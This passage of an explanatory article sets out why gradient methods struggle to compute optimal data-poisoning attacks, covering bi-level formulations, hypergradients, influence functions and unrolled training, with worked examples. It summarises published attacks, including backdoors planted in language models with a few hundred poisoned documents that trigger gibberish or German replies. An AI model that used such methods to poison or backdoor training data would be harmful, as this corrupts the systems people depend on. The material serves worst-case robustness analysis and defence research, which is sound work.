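# Why Gradient-Based Methods Struggle to Compute Data Poisoning Attacks, and What Has Been Proposed Instead

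## What problem does a data poisoner have to solve?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. Attackers can do this because developers gather much of their training data from sources they do not control. Spam filters retrain on mail that includes spammers' messages, and large image and text collections come from the public web. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images, would cost roughly $60.

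Getting bad data into a training set can be cheap, but working out which bad data would do the most damage is a hard optimisation problem because it has another optimisation problem inside it.

The inner problem is training itself. A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $w$ here. A loss function measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ fits a dataset $D$, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest loss:

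$$\hat w(D) \in \arg\min_w \; \mathcal{L}(D, w).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ usually includes a regularisation term, which penalises large parameters. Changing the training set $D$ moves the minimum of the loss. The solution map is the function that takes a training set to the model that training returns, and a poisoner affects the model only by changing this function's input.

### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

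*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, illustrates the usual goals with a street-sign classifier. In an indiscriminate attack, which lowers accuracy on all inputs, the attacker tilts the boundary between the classes until the classifier labels stop signs in general as speed limit signs. A targeted attack changes the output only on chosen inputs, so the classifier mislabels one particular stop sign while its overall accuracy stays the same. Backdoor attacks, which the survey lists separately, work like targeted ones, except that the chosen inputs are those that carry a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels or an odd phrase.

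In a model-targeted attack, the attacker picks the parameters of a model that would do the desired harm, then looks for data that make training return them. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. The same method for finding data works for any goal that can be expressed as a target model. Choosing a good target is a separate problem, for which Suya and colleagues used an existing heuristic.

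Whatever the attacker's goal, a poisoning budget has to limit what they can change, since an attacker who could replace the whole dataset could teach the model anything. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, express this budget as a fraction of the clean training set. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) limits both the number of points the attacker injects and the size of each perturbation. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker only changes the recorded responses of real points, and the budget limits the total change.

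For language models, the share of the data that is poisoned seems to be a poor measure of an attack's strength. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can even strengthen the poison's effect, though the kind of clean data matters a good deal. The hidden behaviour was answering in German after a trigger, and it never appeared when general instruction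 data replaced all the clean number sequences in the mix.

Attackers also differ in how they can change the training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether the attacker changes labels, inputs or both. Lu and colleagues focus on adding points, because an attacker would have to break into the developer's database to alter existing records.

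A real attacker may also know little about the victim's model, and so have to train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that poison computed against it also works on the original. Most research on *optimal* poison instead assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic but justified assuming it as worst-case analysis. Cinà and colleagues add that the assumption is particularly useful for evaluating defences.

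Researchers and defenders compute these attacks mainly to find out how much damage an attacker could do. Within a given budget, a less informed attacker can do no more damage than the best-informed one. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes full-knowledge attacks as showing upper bounds on the harm. But this holds only if the attack is the worst one possible. An attack that has been found, but not proven to be the worst, shows only that at least that much damage is possible. A defender with a poor optimiser will therefore think the model is safer than it is.

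### The bi-level problem

Written out, the attacker's task is

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{B}} \; A\big(\hat w(D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat w(D_p) \in \arg\min_w \; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the poison, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of all poisons that the budget and other restrictions allow. The part after "subject to" is the inner problem, in which the learner trains on clean and poisoned data together without telling them apart. The outer objective $A$ measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker's goal. Nesting one optimisation problem inside another makes this a bi-level problem. Lu and colleagues also describe it as a Stackelberg game, an economics term for a contest in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best reply. Here the attacker is the leader and has to anticipate the learner's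 reply.

Only $A$ changes with the goal. For an indiscriminate attack it is the model's loss on clean data, usually a validation set that the learner did not train on. For a targeted attack, Cinà and colleagues minimise the sum of two losses: one on ordinary clean data, to keep the model working, and one on the chosen inputs under the labels the attacker would like them to have. For a model-targeted attack, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, minimise the distance between the trained parameters and the target ones. (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems, and their example of a target is a classifier that takes trucks for bikes.)

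The inner problem uses $\in$ because several parameter settings may fit the data equally well. When they do, the poison alone does not determine the model, and the attacker has to score whichever solution the training algorithm reaches.

### An example with one poison point

The following version is small enough to solve by hand and still shows what goes wrong. A learner fits a line through the origin, $y = wx$, to one clean point $(1, 1)$ and one poison point $(x, -1)$. The attacker has fixed the poison's label at $-1$ and may place $x$ anywhere between $-3$ and $3$. The learner minimises

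$$(w-1)^2 + (xw+1)^2 + w^2,$$

where the terms are the squared error on the clean point, the squared error on the poison point and the regularisation penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $(w-1) + x(xw+1) + w = 0$, and so the solution map is

$$w(x) = \frac{1-x}{2+x^2}.$$

The second derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $4 + 2x^2$, which is never less than 4. The inner problem is therefore strongly convex, meaning the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a fixed parabola. It has exactly one minimum, which the learner can easily find.

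The attacker maximises the clean loss $(w-1)^2$. Substituting the solution map turns this into a function of $x$ alone,

$$F(x) = \left(\frac{x^2+x+1}{x^2+2}\right)^2.$$

The slope of $F$ has the same sign as $2 + 2x - x^2$, so $F$ rises between $x = 1 - \sqrt{3} \approx -0.73$ and $x = 1 + \sqrt{3} \approx 2.73$, and falls outside that interval.

| Poison position $x$ | Fitted slope $w$ | Clean loss |
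|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.364 | 0.405 |
| −1 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| −0.73 | 0.683 | 0.100 |
| 0 (same as no poison) | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 2.73 | −0.183 | 1.400 |
| 3 | −0.182 | 1.397 |

The loss has two local maxima, where no small move of the poison point helps the attacker. One is at $x = 2.73$, with a loss of 1.40, and the other is at the boundary $x = -3$, with a loss of 0.405. The poison point does harm in a different way at each. A line of slope $-1/x$ would fit it perfectly, and it pulls the learned line toward that slope with a weight of $x^2$. When $x$ is positive, the pull is toward a negative slope, and the attacker can make the learned slope negative. Moving the point further out increases its weight but brings the slope that fits it closer to zero, and the two effects balance at 2.73. When $x$ is negative, the slope that fits the poison point is positive. At $x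 = -1$ the point lies on the line $y = x$, which fits the clean point perfectly, so adding it improves the model. The point does harm only far to the left, where it flattens the line. At $x = -3$, it pulls toward a slope of a third with a weight of nine.

Suppose the attacker searches by gradient ascent, moving $x$ in small steps in whichever direction increases the loss. The search reaches the strong attack if it starts anywhere to the right of $-0.73$. If it starts to the left of that point, it stops at $-3$, where the attack does less than a third of the possible damage. A defender who ran this search from $x = -1$ would wrongly report a worst case of 0.405.

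Even when the learner's problem is convex, the attacker's problem may not be tractable. The learner's objective is convex in $w$ with the data held fixed, whereas the attacker maximises a function of $x$, with $w$ solved again for each $x$. Convexity in $w$ does not guarantee that this function is concave in $x$, with a single peak, as the attacker needs.

The same difference between the learner's problem and the attacker's appears at realistic sizes. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study a setting very close to the example, in which the poison points have labels fixed in advance and features free within a box, and the attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data. They prove that the learner's problem is strongly convex, so they only need to solve it once. The attacker's problem is non-convex,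 so they start a local solver from five random positions and keep the best result. With a budget of 5%, the attacks they found cut test accuracy by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset, 13 on banknote measurements and 1.4 on breast-cancer biopsies. They stress that these are local solutions with no guarantee of optimality, so the low figure for the biopsies does not show that the biopsy model is robust.

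Five starts are very likely to be enough in the one-point example. A start drawn uniformly at random from the allowed range lands on the wrong side of $-0.73$ about 38% of the time, so all five would land there less than 1% of the time. The same calculation isn't possible for the spam data. At a 20% budget, Costa and colleagues' attacker places 276 points with 57 free features each, over 15,000 coordinates in all, and nobody knows how many peaks the objective has or what share of starts would lead to the highest one. For some versions of the problem, such as choosing the best set of labels to flip, finding the true optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

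### Where gradient methods run into trouble

Local maxima are a difficulty even when everything else works, and outside toy problems much else does not.

The first problem in practice is the amount of computation. In the example, a formula gives $w(x)$, but for most models the attacker can learn exactly what a poison point does only by training on it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes the usual loop for regression models, in which the attacker must initialise the parameters and train the model again for every update of the poison. This is feasible for a small regression but not for a large neural network, and the shortcuts that avoid full retraining introduce their own errors.

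The gradient can also be zero or fail to exist. The clean loss $(w-1)^2$ does not contain $x$, so differentiating it with respect to $x$ while holding $w$ fixed gives zero. Lu and colleagues point out that simple gradient algorithms make no progress for this reason. The attacker has to differentiate the solution map, which may not be differentiable everywhere. Wang and colleagues consider learners that must respect constraints, such as a traffic model with minimum and maximum lengths for a signal's green phase. The fitted parameters then often vary continuously with the data but have kinks where the gradient does not exist.

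Following a correct gradient can still lead to the weaker attack, as it does from $x = -1$ in the example. The problem is worse for neural networks because their training loss is not convex either. The same data can yield different models from different random starts, so a gradient computed through one training run may poorly predict the poison's effect in another.

Finally, gradient-based methods need data that can change by small amounts. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between two words, and NIST names the discreteness of text as one reason why meaningful poison is harder to construct for language than for images. Tabular data can be discrete too. The biopsy records that Costa and colleagues use contain whole-number scores from 1 to 10, which they treat as continuous. This can only add to the attacker's options, so the optimum of their problem is still an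 upper bound on how much a realisable attack could affect the training loss. But the resulting poison may contain a score such as 3.7, which a pathologist would not record.

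## How is a gradient taken through a trained model?

To improve a poison point by small steps, an attacker has to know how the objective $A$ changes with the point's position $x$. Since $x$ affects $A$ only through the trained parameters $\hat w$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dA}{dx} = \left(\frac{d\hat w}{dx}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w A(\hat w).$$

This is the hypergradient, which some papers call the metagradient. The factor $\nabla_w A$ is an ordinary gradient, the kind every training program computes. The derivative of the solution map, $d\hat w/dx$, is hard to compute because most models have no formula for $\hat w(x)$ to differentiate. Implicit differentiation gets this derivative from the fact that the trained model is at a minimum of its loss. Unrolling treats training as one long calculation and differentiates it step by step.

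### Implicit differentiation

Let $\mathcal{L}(x, w)$ be the training loss when the poison point is at $x$. At the minimum, the loss has zero slope in every parameter direction:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x, \hat w(x)) = 0.$$

This stationarity condition holds wherever the attacker puts the point, because the learner trains again each time. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as $x$ moves, and its total derivative with respect to $x$ is also zero. Since $x$ enters both directly and through $\hat w$, that derivative has two parts:

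$$B + H\,\frac{d\hat w}{dx} = 0, \qquad B = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}, \qquad H = \nabla^2_w \mathcal{L}.$$

$B$ is the slope that appears when the poison moves and the parameters stay put. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it gives the slope that appears when the parameters move. The parameters have to shift by just enough for the two to cancel. Solving for that shift and substituting it into the chain rule gives

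$$\frac{d\hat w}{dx} = -H^{-1}B, \qquad \frac{dA}{dx} = -B^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_w A.$$

In the one-point example, the slope of the training loss is $2\left[(2+x^2)w + x - 1\right]$. Differentiating this gives $H = 2(2+x^2)$ and $B = 2(2xw+1)$, so

$$\frac{dw}{dx} = -\frac{2xw+1}{2+x^2}.$$

At $x = 1$ the trained slope is $w = 0$ and the derivative is $-1/3$. The clean loss $(w-1)^2$ changes at a rate of $-2$ per unit of $w$ there, so it rises at a rate of $2/3$ as the poison point moves right. Differentiating the explicit solution map gives the same answer, but the implicit method uses only the trained value of $w$, which a computer can find for models that have no closed formula.

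The derivation makes several assumptions. Training must have reached an optimum, because otherwise the slope is not zero, and that optimum must be unique, or $\hat w(x)$ is not a function. The loss needs second derivatives. $H$ must be invertible, because if the loss is flat in some direction, the equation does not determine how far the parameters move in that direction. No constraint may be active, because a parameter at its limit can be optimal even where the slope is not zero, a case the next section covers. For smooth, unconstrained learners, the hypergradient always exists if the training loss is strongly convex and its gradient changes at a bounded rate (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023, *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*). The example and regularised logistic regression meet these conditions, but neural networks do not.

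### Avoiding the inverse

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. The largest network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked in 2017 had more than 450,000 parameters, which is small by current standards. Its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and take up about 800 gigabytes.

The attacker can get by without the inverse. The formula needs only the product of $H^{-1}$ with the single vector $\nabla_w A$, so it is enough to solve

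$$Hv = \nabla_w A$$

for $v$ and then compute $-B^{\top}v$. That is one linear system, however many poison coordinates there are. In the example, $v = -2/6 = -1/3$ and $B = 2$, which gives $2/3$ again.

The method of conjugate gradients solves the system without ever writing $H$ down. The solution $v$ is also the lowest point of the bowl $\tfrac12 v^{\top}Hv - v^{\top}\nabla_w A$. The method walks down this bowl, choosing each direction so that progress along it does not undo earlier progress. Each step requires only the product of $H$ with some vector $u$, and two ordinary gradients are enough to approximate that:

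$$Hu \approx \frac{\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x,\, w+hu) - \nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x,\, w)}{h} \quad \text{for small } h.$$

An exact solution can take $p$ steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation (Koh and Liang, 2017, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*).

Even with conjugate gradients, the attacker still has to retrain the model accurately after every change to the poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that if training stops at too loose a tolerance, the gradient may be too imprecise to use.

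### The first attacks

Biggio and colleagues used this approach in 2012 against support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Training an SVM is a constrained optimization problem, so its optimum satisfies the KKT conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that replace the simpler condition that the gradient is zero. These conditions sort the training points into three groups: those exactly on the edge of the margin, those inside it or on the wrong side, and those outside it on the correct side, which don't influence the boundary. The points on the edge satisfy equations, and differentiating these gives a linear system for how the SVM changes with the poison.

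That system is valid only while no training point changes group. It is hard to calculate how far the poison point can move before that happens, so the attack takes small steps of fixed length and updates the SVM after each one. It starts from a copy of a real point with its label flipped. If the poison point moves into the third group, it loses all influence and the search stops, so the choice of starting point matters.

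The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, a single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the rate from the initial label flip alone. During the attack, the image of a 7 blurred toward a 1. Results varied a lot between runs, as one would expect with so little training data.

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) turned this into a general method. It collects the equations among the learner's KKT conditions into one system and differentiates that system with the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which a system of equations defines some variables as a smooth function of the others. The method requires a convex learner and data that can change continuously. It also requires the system's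 matrix of derivatives to have full rank, which is the counterpart of an invertible Hessian.

Their attacks were model-targeted, which meant bringing the trained model close to a target model while keeping the changes to the data small. In one, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The optimised changes did this with an effort score of 232, compared with 390 for setting the word's frequency to zero in every email. But the attacker could edit the features of all 4,601 emails, so the result is little evidence of what an attacker who controls only a few could do.

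Another of their examples has an exact solution and shows that the best attack depends strongly on how effort is defined. The number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year fell over the twentieth century, with a fitted trend of about −0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide the warming by altering the yearly counts. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole series, changing each year by at most about 5 days. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record, by roughly 170 days when calculated from the rounded trend.

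*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) attacks linear models that also select features. One of them, LASSO, penalises the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The absolute value has a kink at zero, where its slope could be anything from −1 to 1, so in principle the attacker would have a set of directions to explore. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by using the stationarity condition at the trained optimum, which determines a single value for the slope, and assuming that the condition would still hold as the poison changed.

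They tested the attack on a detector for malicious PDF files that counts 114 keywords and trains on 300 files. When poison made up 20% of the training data, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. Two related methods, ridge regression and the elastic net, did slightly better. With under 5% poison, the features LASSO selected already overlapped with its original selection hardly more than a random selection would. An attacker who had only similar data, not the actual training set, did about as well.

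These numbers probably overstate the danger to a developer who keeps tuning the model. Xiao and colleagues held the strength of the penalty fixed while they added poison. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that this makes the results too pessimistic. When the defender in their experiments re-tuned the penalty on a small trusted dataset, the penalty grew with the amount of poison and dampened the attack.

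### Influence functions

Statisticians had used the same formula since the 1970s to find out which data points matter most to a fitted model. Instead of moving a point, they change its weight. Suppose the loss counts a point $z$ an extra $\epsilon$ times, and let $\ell(z, w)$ be the loss on that point. The gradient $\nabla_w \ell$ then takes the place of $B$, and

$$\frac{d\hat w}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_w \ell(z, \hat w).$$

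This is the influence function of $z$ on the parameters. To estimate the effect of removing $z$ without retraining, one uses the derivative to extrapolate linearly to the value of $\epsilon$ that cancels $z$. Koh and Liang describe this as approximating the loss by a quadratic and taking a single Newton step, which goes directly to the quadratic's minimum.

In the running example, the influence estimate is wrong because it uses the Hessian from before the poison point is removed. With the poison at $x = 1$, the fitted slope is 0, the poison point's own gradient is 2, and $H = 6$, so the estimate for removing the point is $w = 2/6 = 1/3$. Retraining gives $w = 2/4 = 1/2$, because removing the point also removes its share of the curvature and lowers the Hessian from 6 to 4. One point among many thousands hardly affects the curvature, and for a logistic regression on 55,000 digit images, Koh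 and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. Removing a block of coordinated poison is a bigger change than removing one point. The formula has other problems in deep networks, which a later section covers.

Koh and Liang's attack nudges a training image in the direction that most increases the loss on one chosen test image, retrains the model, and repeats these steps 100 times. They point out that this is mathematically equivalent to the earlier attacks of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu.

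The attacks targeted an image network trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish. Each attack aimed to flip the prediction on one test image and used its own poisoned training set. Changing one training image, too slightly for the eye to notice, flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

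This attack succeeded on a deep network in which only the last layer was trained. The other layers were frozen, so training amounted to logistic regression on fixed features, for which the formula's assumptions hold. The frozen layers also magnified the changes to the images. The images moved by less than 1% of the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that distance when measured in the final layer's features.

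### Unrolling the training run

When all the layers of a network are training, there is usually no exact optimum to differentiate at. Unrolling does not need one. Suppose the learner runs gradient descent with step size $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x, w_t).$$

Each update is a formula in $x$ and $w_t$, so it can be differentiated like any other. Writing $Z_t$ for $dw_t/dx$, and $H_t$ and $B_t$ for the earlier matrices evaluated at step $t$, gives

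$$Z_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,Z_t - \eta B_t, \qquad Z_0 = 0.$$

Forward mode carries $Z_t$ along while the model trains. After $T$ steps the hypergradient is $Z_T^{\top}\nabla_w A(w_T)$. Reverse mode gets the same number from the other end. It first trains the model, then sets $a_T = \nabla_w A(w_T)$ and works back through the steps with

$$a_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,a_{t+1},$$

adding $-\eta B_t^{\top}a_{t+1}$ to a running total at each one. This is backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, applied to the whole training run.

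*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) compares the time and memory each mode needs. The paper is about tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, but the mathematics is the same for poison. Forward mode takes about as long as $m$ training runs, where $m$ is the number of quantities to adjust. Reverse mode takes a small multiple of one run, whatever $m$ is, but it must revisit every intermediate state of the model. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) uses forward mode because its memory use does not grow with the length of training.

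| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit, explicit inverse | full training, plus about $p^3$ | $p^2$ |
| Implicit, conjugate gradients | full training, plus a few gradients per solver step | a few vectors of length $p$ |
| Unrolling, forward mode | about $m$ training runs | $p \times m$, or less if the run is repeated for each coordinate |
| Unrolling, reverse mode | a small multiple of one run of $T$ steps | grows with $T$, at least $p \times T$ |

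Forward mode is the obvious choice for tuning a learning rate, where $m$ is 1. But a poisoner may have thousands of coordinates to adjust. The spam attack in the previous section has about 15,000, so forward mode would multiply the computation needed for training by that number. Poisoners therefore use reverse mode and have to deal with its memory use.

*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) proposed recovering the intermediate states by running training backwards instead of storing them. This works for gradient descent with momentum, which moves the parameters by a running velocity. Subtracting the velocity gives the previous parameters, and the gradient there gives the previous velocity, though rounding errors need some care. REPLAY, a later algorithm discussed below, saves some of the states and reruns training between them to recover the others.

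### What happens when the unrolling is cut short

Attackers also save time by unrolling fewer steps than the victim's training would take. In the running example at $x = 1$, with a step size of 0.1 and an initial value of $w = 0$, the recursion becomes $Z_{t+1} = 0.4\,Z_t - 0.2$. The estimated derivative is −0.2 after one step, −0.28 after two and −0.312 after three, approaching the true value of −1/3.

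The model is at its optimum throughout this calculation, since $w = 0$ is the trained value at $x = 1$. The estimates are still too small because of truncation bias. They are computed for a learner that takes only one, two or three steps, and if the poison moved, that learner would cover only part of the distance to its new optimum.

With one parameter and a start at the optimum, the bias only shrinks the gradient, and an attacker could compensate by taking longer steps. With many parameters, the bias also changes the gradient's direction, because the estimate falls further short along directions with lower curvature. Suppose a second parameter direction has a curvature of 0.1, compared with 6 for the first. After three steps, the estimate includes 94% of the response along the first direction but only 3% along the second. The second takes over 270 steps to reach 94%.

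Starting away from the optimum can even give the derivative the wrong sign. The table follows the example at $x = -1$, where the true derivative is $1/9$, or about 0.111. For comparison, it also shows the result of substituting the half-trained $w_t$ into the implicit formula.

| Training steps | Model $w_t$ | Unrolled derivative | Implicit formula at $w_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.200 | −0.067 |
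| 2 | 0.560 | −0.120 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.624 | −0.024 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0.076 | 0.107 |
| fully trained | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

An attacker who unrolled three steps would move the point to the right, although the damage to a fully trained model increases to the left. The stronger attack in this case is to the right, so the error would help, but only by luck.

The unrolled derivative is exact for a victim that starts from the same parameters and stops after $T$ steps, and the implicit formula gives the wrong answer for that victim. The unrolled derivative is biased when the attacker unrolls fewer steps than the victim trains for.

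### Poisoning a network from end to end

Muñoz-González and colleagues applied these ideas to poisoning in 2017 with back-gradient optimisation. Their attack trains the model for a limited number of steps $T$, differentiates through those steps in reverse mode while recomputing the earlier parameters, moves the poison point along the resulting gradient, and repeats the process. It adjusts one point at a time and keeps the labels fixed.

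Both shortcuts can introduce errors. Plain gradient descent is harder to reverse than momentum because each step used the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the backward pass does not have yet. The published pseudocode uses the gradient at the later parameters instead. In the running example at $x = -1$, reversing the first step this way leads from 0.4 back to 0.24, although the model started at 0. Smaller training steps reduce the mismatch. For truncation, Muñoz-González and colleagues chose $T$ so that the gradients were stable, with values between 60 and 200 in most experiments. But a stable gradient can still be inaccurate. Along the direction with curvature 0.1 above, 60 steps capture only 45% of the response, and one more step adds only about half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for convergence.

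Even so, the attack worked on small models. The first experiments used a spam dataset and a ransomware dataset, with 100 training examples and up to 20 poison points. When the attacker controlled 15% of the spam training set, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and the error of a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons reached 25%. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. Poison computed against one linear model worked nearly as well on the other and somewhat less well on the network. Poison computed against the network did much less harm to the linear models.

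They also attacked a logistic regression trained on 1,000 images to recognise all ten handwritten digits. Poison points making up just under 6% of the training data almost doubled its error rate. A separate attack, meant to make the model read 8s as 3s, raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% with less than 4% poison.

The last experiment was the first to poison a deep network through all of its layers. The convolutional network, with over 450,000 parameters, was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. Over five random splits of the data, ten optimised poison images raised its error slightly, but not significantly. Ten poison points optimised against a logistic regression on the same task raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seem more resilient, at least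 in this simple case and with less than 1% poison, and called for a more systematic study.

The comparison with logistic regression shows that ten points were enough to hurt at least one model on this task. The network may have been harder to poison, or the attack may have been worse at finding the points that would have hurt it, and the comparison doesn't show which. Logistic regression is convex, so its computed gradients come close to the true ones if the unrolling is long enough, but this isn't guaranteed for the network. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later ran reverse-mode attacks on deep networks with both small and large shares of poison, and found that the attack can have a stronger effect on the later layers.

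## When does that gradient not exist?

The hypergradient formula assumes a smooth training loss and unconstrained parameters. Many learners violate these assumptions, including SVMs, LASSO and any model with bounded weights. Their trained parameters, as a function of the poison, have kinks where the gradient does not exist, and often flat stretches where moving the poison does not change the parameters.

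### A constraint in the running example

Suppose the developer knows that $y$ never falls as $x$ rises, and therefore requires $w \ge 0$. The learner keeps its old solution when that is allowed and otherwise stops at zero:

$$w(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1-x}{2+x^2}\right).$$

The trained weight is now 0 for every $x \ge 1$. The solution map has slope $-1/3$ just to the left of $x = 1$ and slope 0 just to the right, so it has no derivative at $x = 1$.

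At $x = 2$ the derivative does exist and equals 0, but the implicit formula gives $-1/6$ at the trained weight $w = 0$. The formula requires the slope of the training loss to be zero at that weight, but the slope is 2, so the loss would keep falling if $w$ could go below zero.

These two failures are easy to confuse. The gradient does not exist at the kink, but everywhere above $x = 1$ it exists and the unconstrained formula gives the wrong value for it.

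In this example the wrong gradient does no harm. The clean loss is 1 for every $x \ge 1$, which is now the most damage the attacker can do, so the poison point just drifts to the right. With two weights it can be worse. Suppose a constraint holds $w_1$ at zero while $w_2$ is free, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only $w_2$ can respond to the poison, at a rate of $-B_2/H_{22} = -1$. The unconstrained formula $-H^{-1}B$ lets both weights respond and gives $+1$ for $w_2$. An attacker who used it would push $w_2$ in the wrong direction.

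The KKT conditions give each inequality constraint a multiplier $u \ge 0$, which measures how strongly the constraint offsets the slope of the loss. The active set consists of the constraints that hold with equality at the solution. Strict complementarity means that every active constraint has a positive multiplier. In the example, $u = 2(x-1)$ for $x \ge 1$. At $x = 2$ the multiplier is 2, and a small change in the poison leaves the constraint active. At $x = 1$ the weight and the multiplier are both zero, so strict complementarity fails, and a small decrease in $x$ makes the constraint inactive.

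The gradient can fail to exist even when the learner's loss and constraints are all smooth. In *Bilevel Learning*, Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues give the example of a learner that picks the number between 0 and 1 closest to $x$. Its solution map has a kink at $x = 0$, so it has no derivative there.

### Hinge loss and LASSO

SVMs use the hinge loss, which is zero for a point that is on the correct side by at least a set margin and rises linearly otherwise. Take an SVM with a single weight, a clean point at 1 with label $+1$, and a poison point at $x$ with label $-1$. Training minimises

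$$\tfrac12 w^2 + 2\max(0,\,1-w) + 2\max(0,\,1+xw).$$

Solving this by hand for $x$ between $-3$ and $3$ gives six pieces. In the table, "violating" means inside the margin or on the wrong side, and "clear" means beyond the margin on the correct side.

| Poison position $x$ | Trained weight $w$ | Clean point | Poison point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | $1$ | on the edge | clear |
| −1 to −0.71 | $-1/x$ | clear | on the edge |
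| −0.71 to −0.5 | $-2x$ | clear | violating |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | $1$ | on the edge | violating |
| 0.5 to 1.37 | $2-2x$ | violating | violating |
| 1.37 to 3 | $-1/x$ | violating | on the edge |

Each kink occurs where a point changes group. The weight is flat on the far left because a clear point has no influence. It is also flat from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, where the poison point does influence the weight, but the clean point on the edge exactly cancels its effect.

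If the attacker maximises the hinge loss on the clean point, the damage is zero for every $x$ up to 0.5. It then rises to 1.73 at $x = 1.37$ and falls to 1.33 at $x = 3$. A gradient search that starts below 0.5, which covers 58% of the range, never moves and finds no damage. The label-flipped copy that Biggio and colleagues used as a starting point would be at $x = 1$, where the damage rises at a rate of 2.

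LASSO's penalty also produces flat stretches. If we replace $w^2$ with $|w|$ in the running example and drop the constraint, the two squared errors have a combined slope of $2(x-1)$ at $w = 0$. The absolute value can balance any slope between $-1$ and $1$, so the trained weight is exactly zero for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. An attacker who starts at $x = 0$ follows the gradient to $x = 0.5$, where the clean loss is 1.00, and stops there because the gradient beyond is zero. A poison point at $x = 3$ would have produced a loss of 1.32. With the original squared penalty, the same start leads to the strongest attack.

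### Are kinks too rare to matter?

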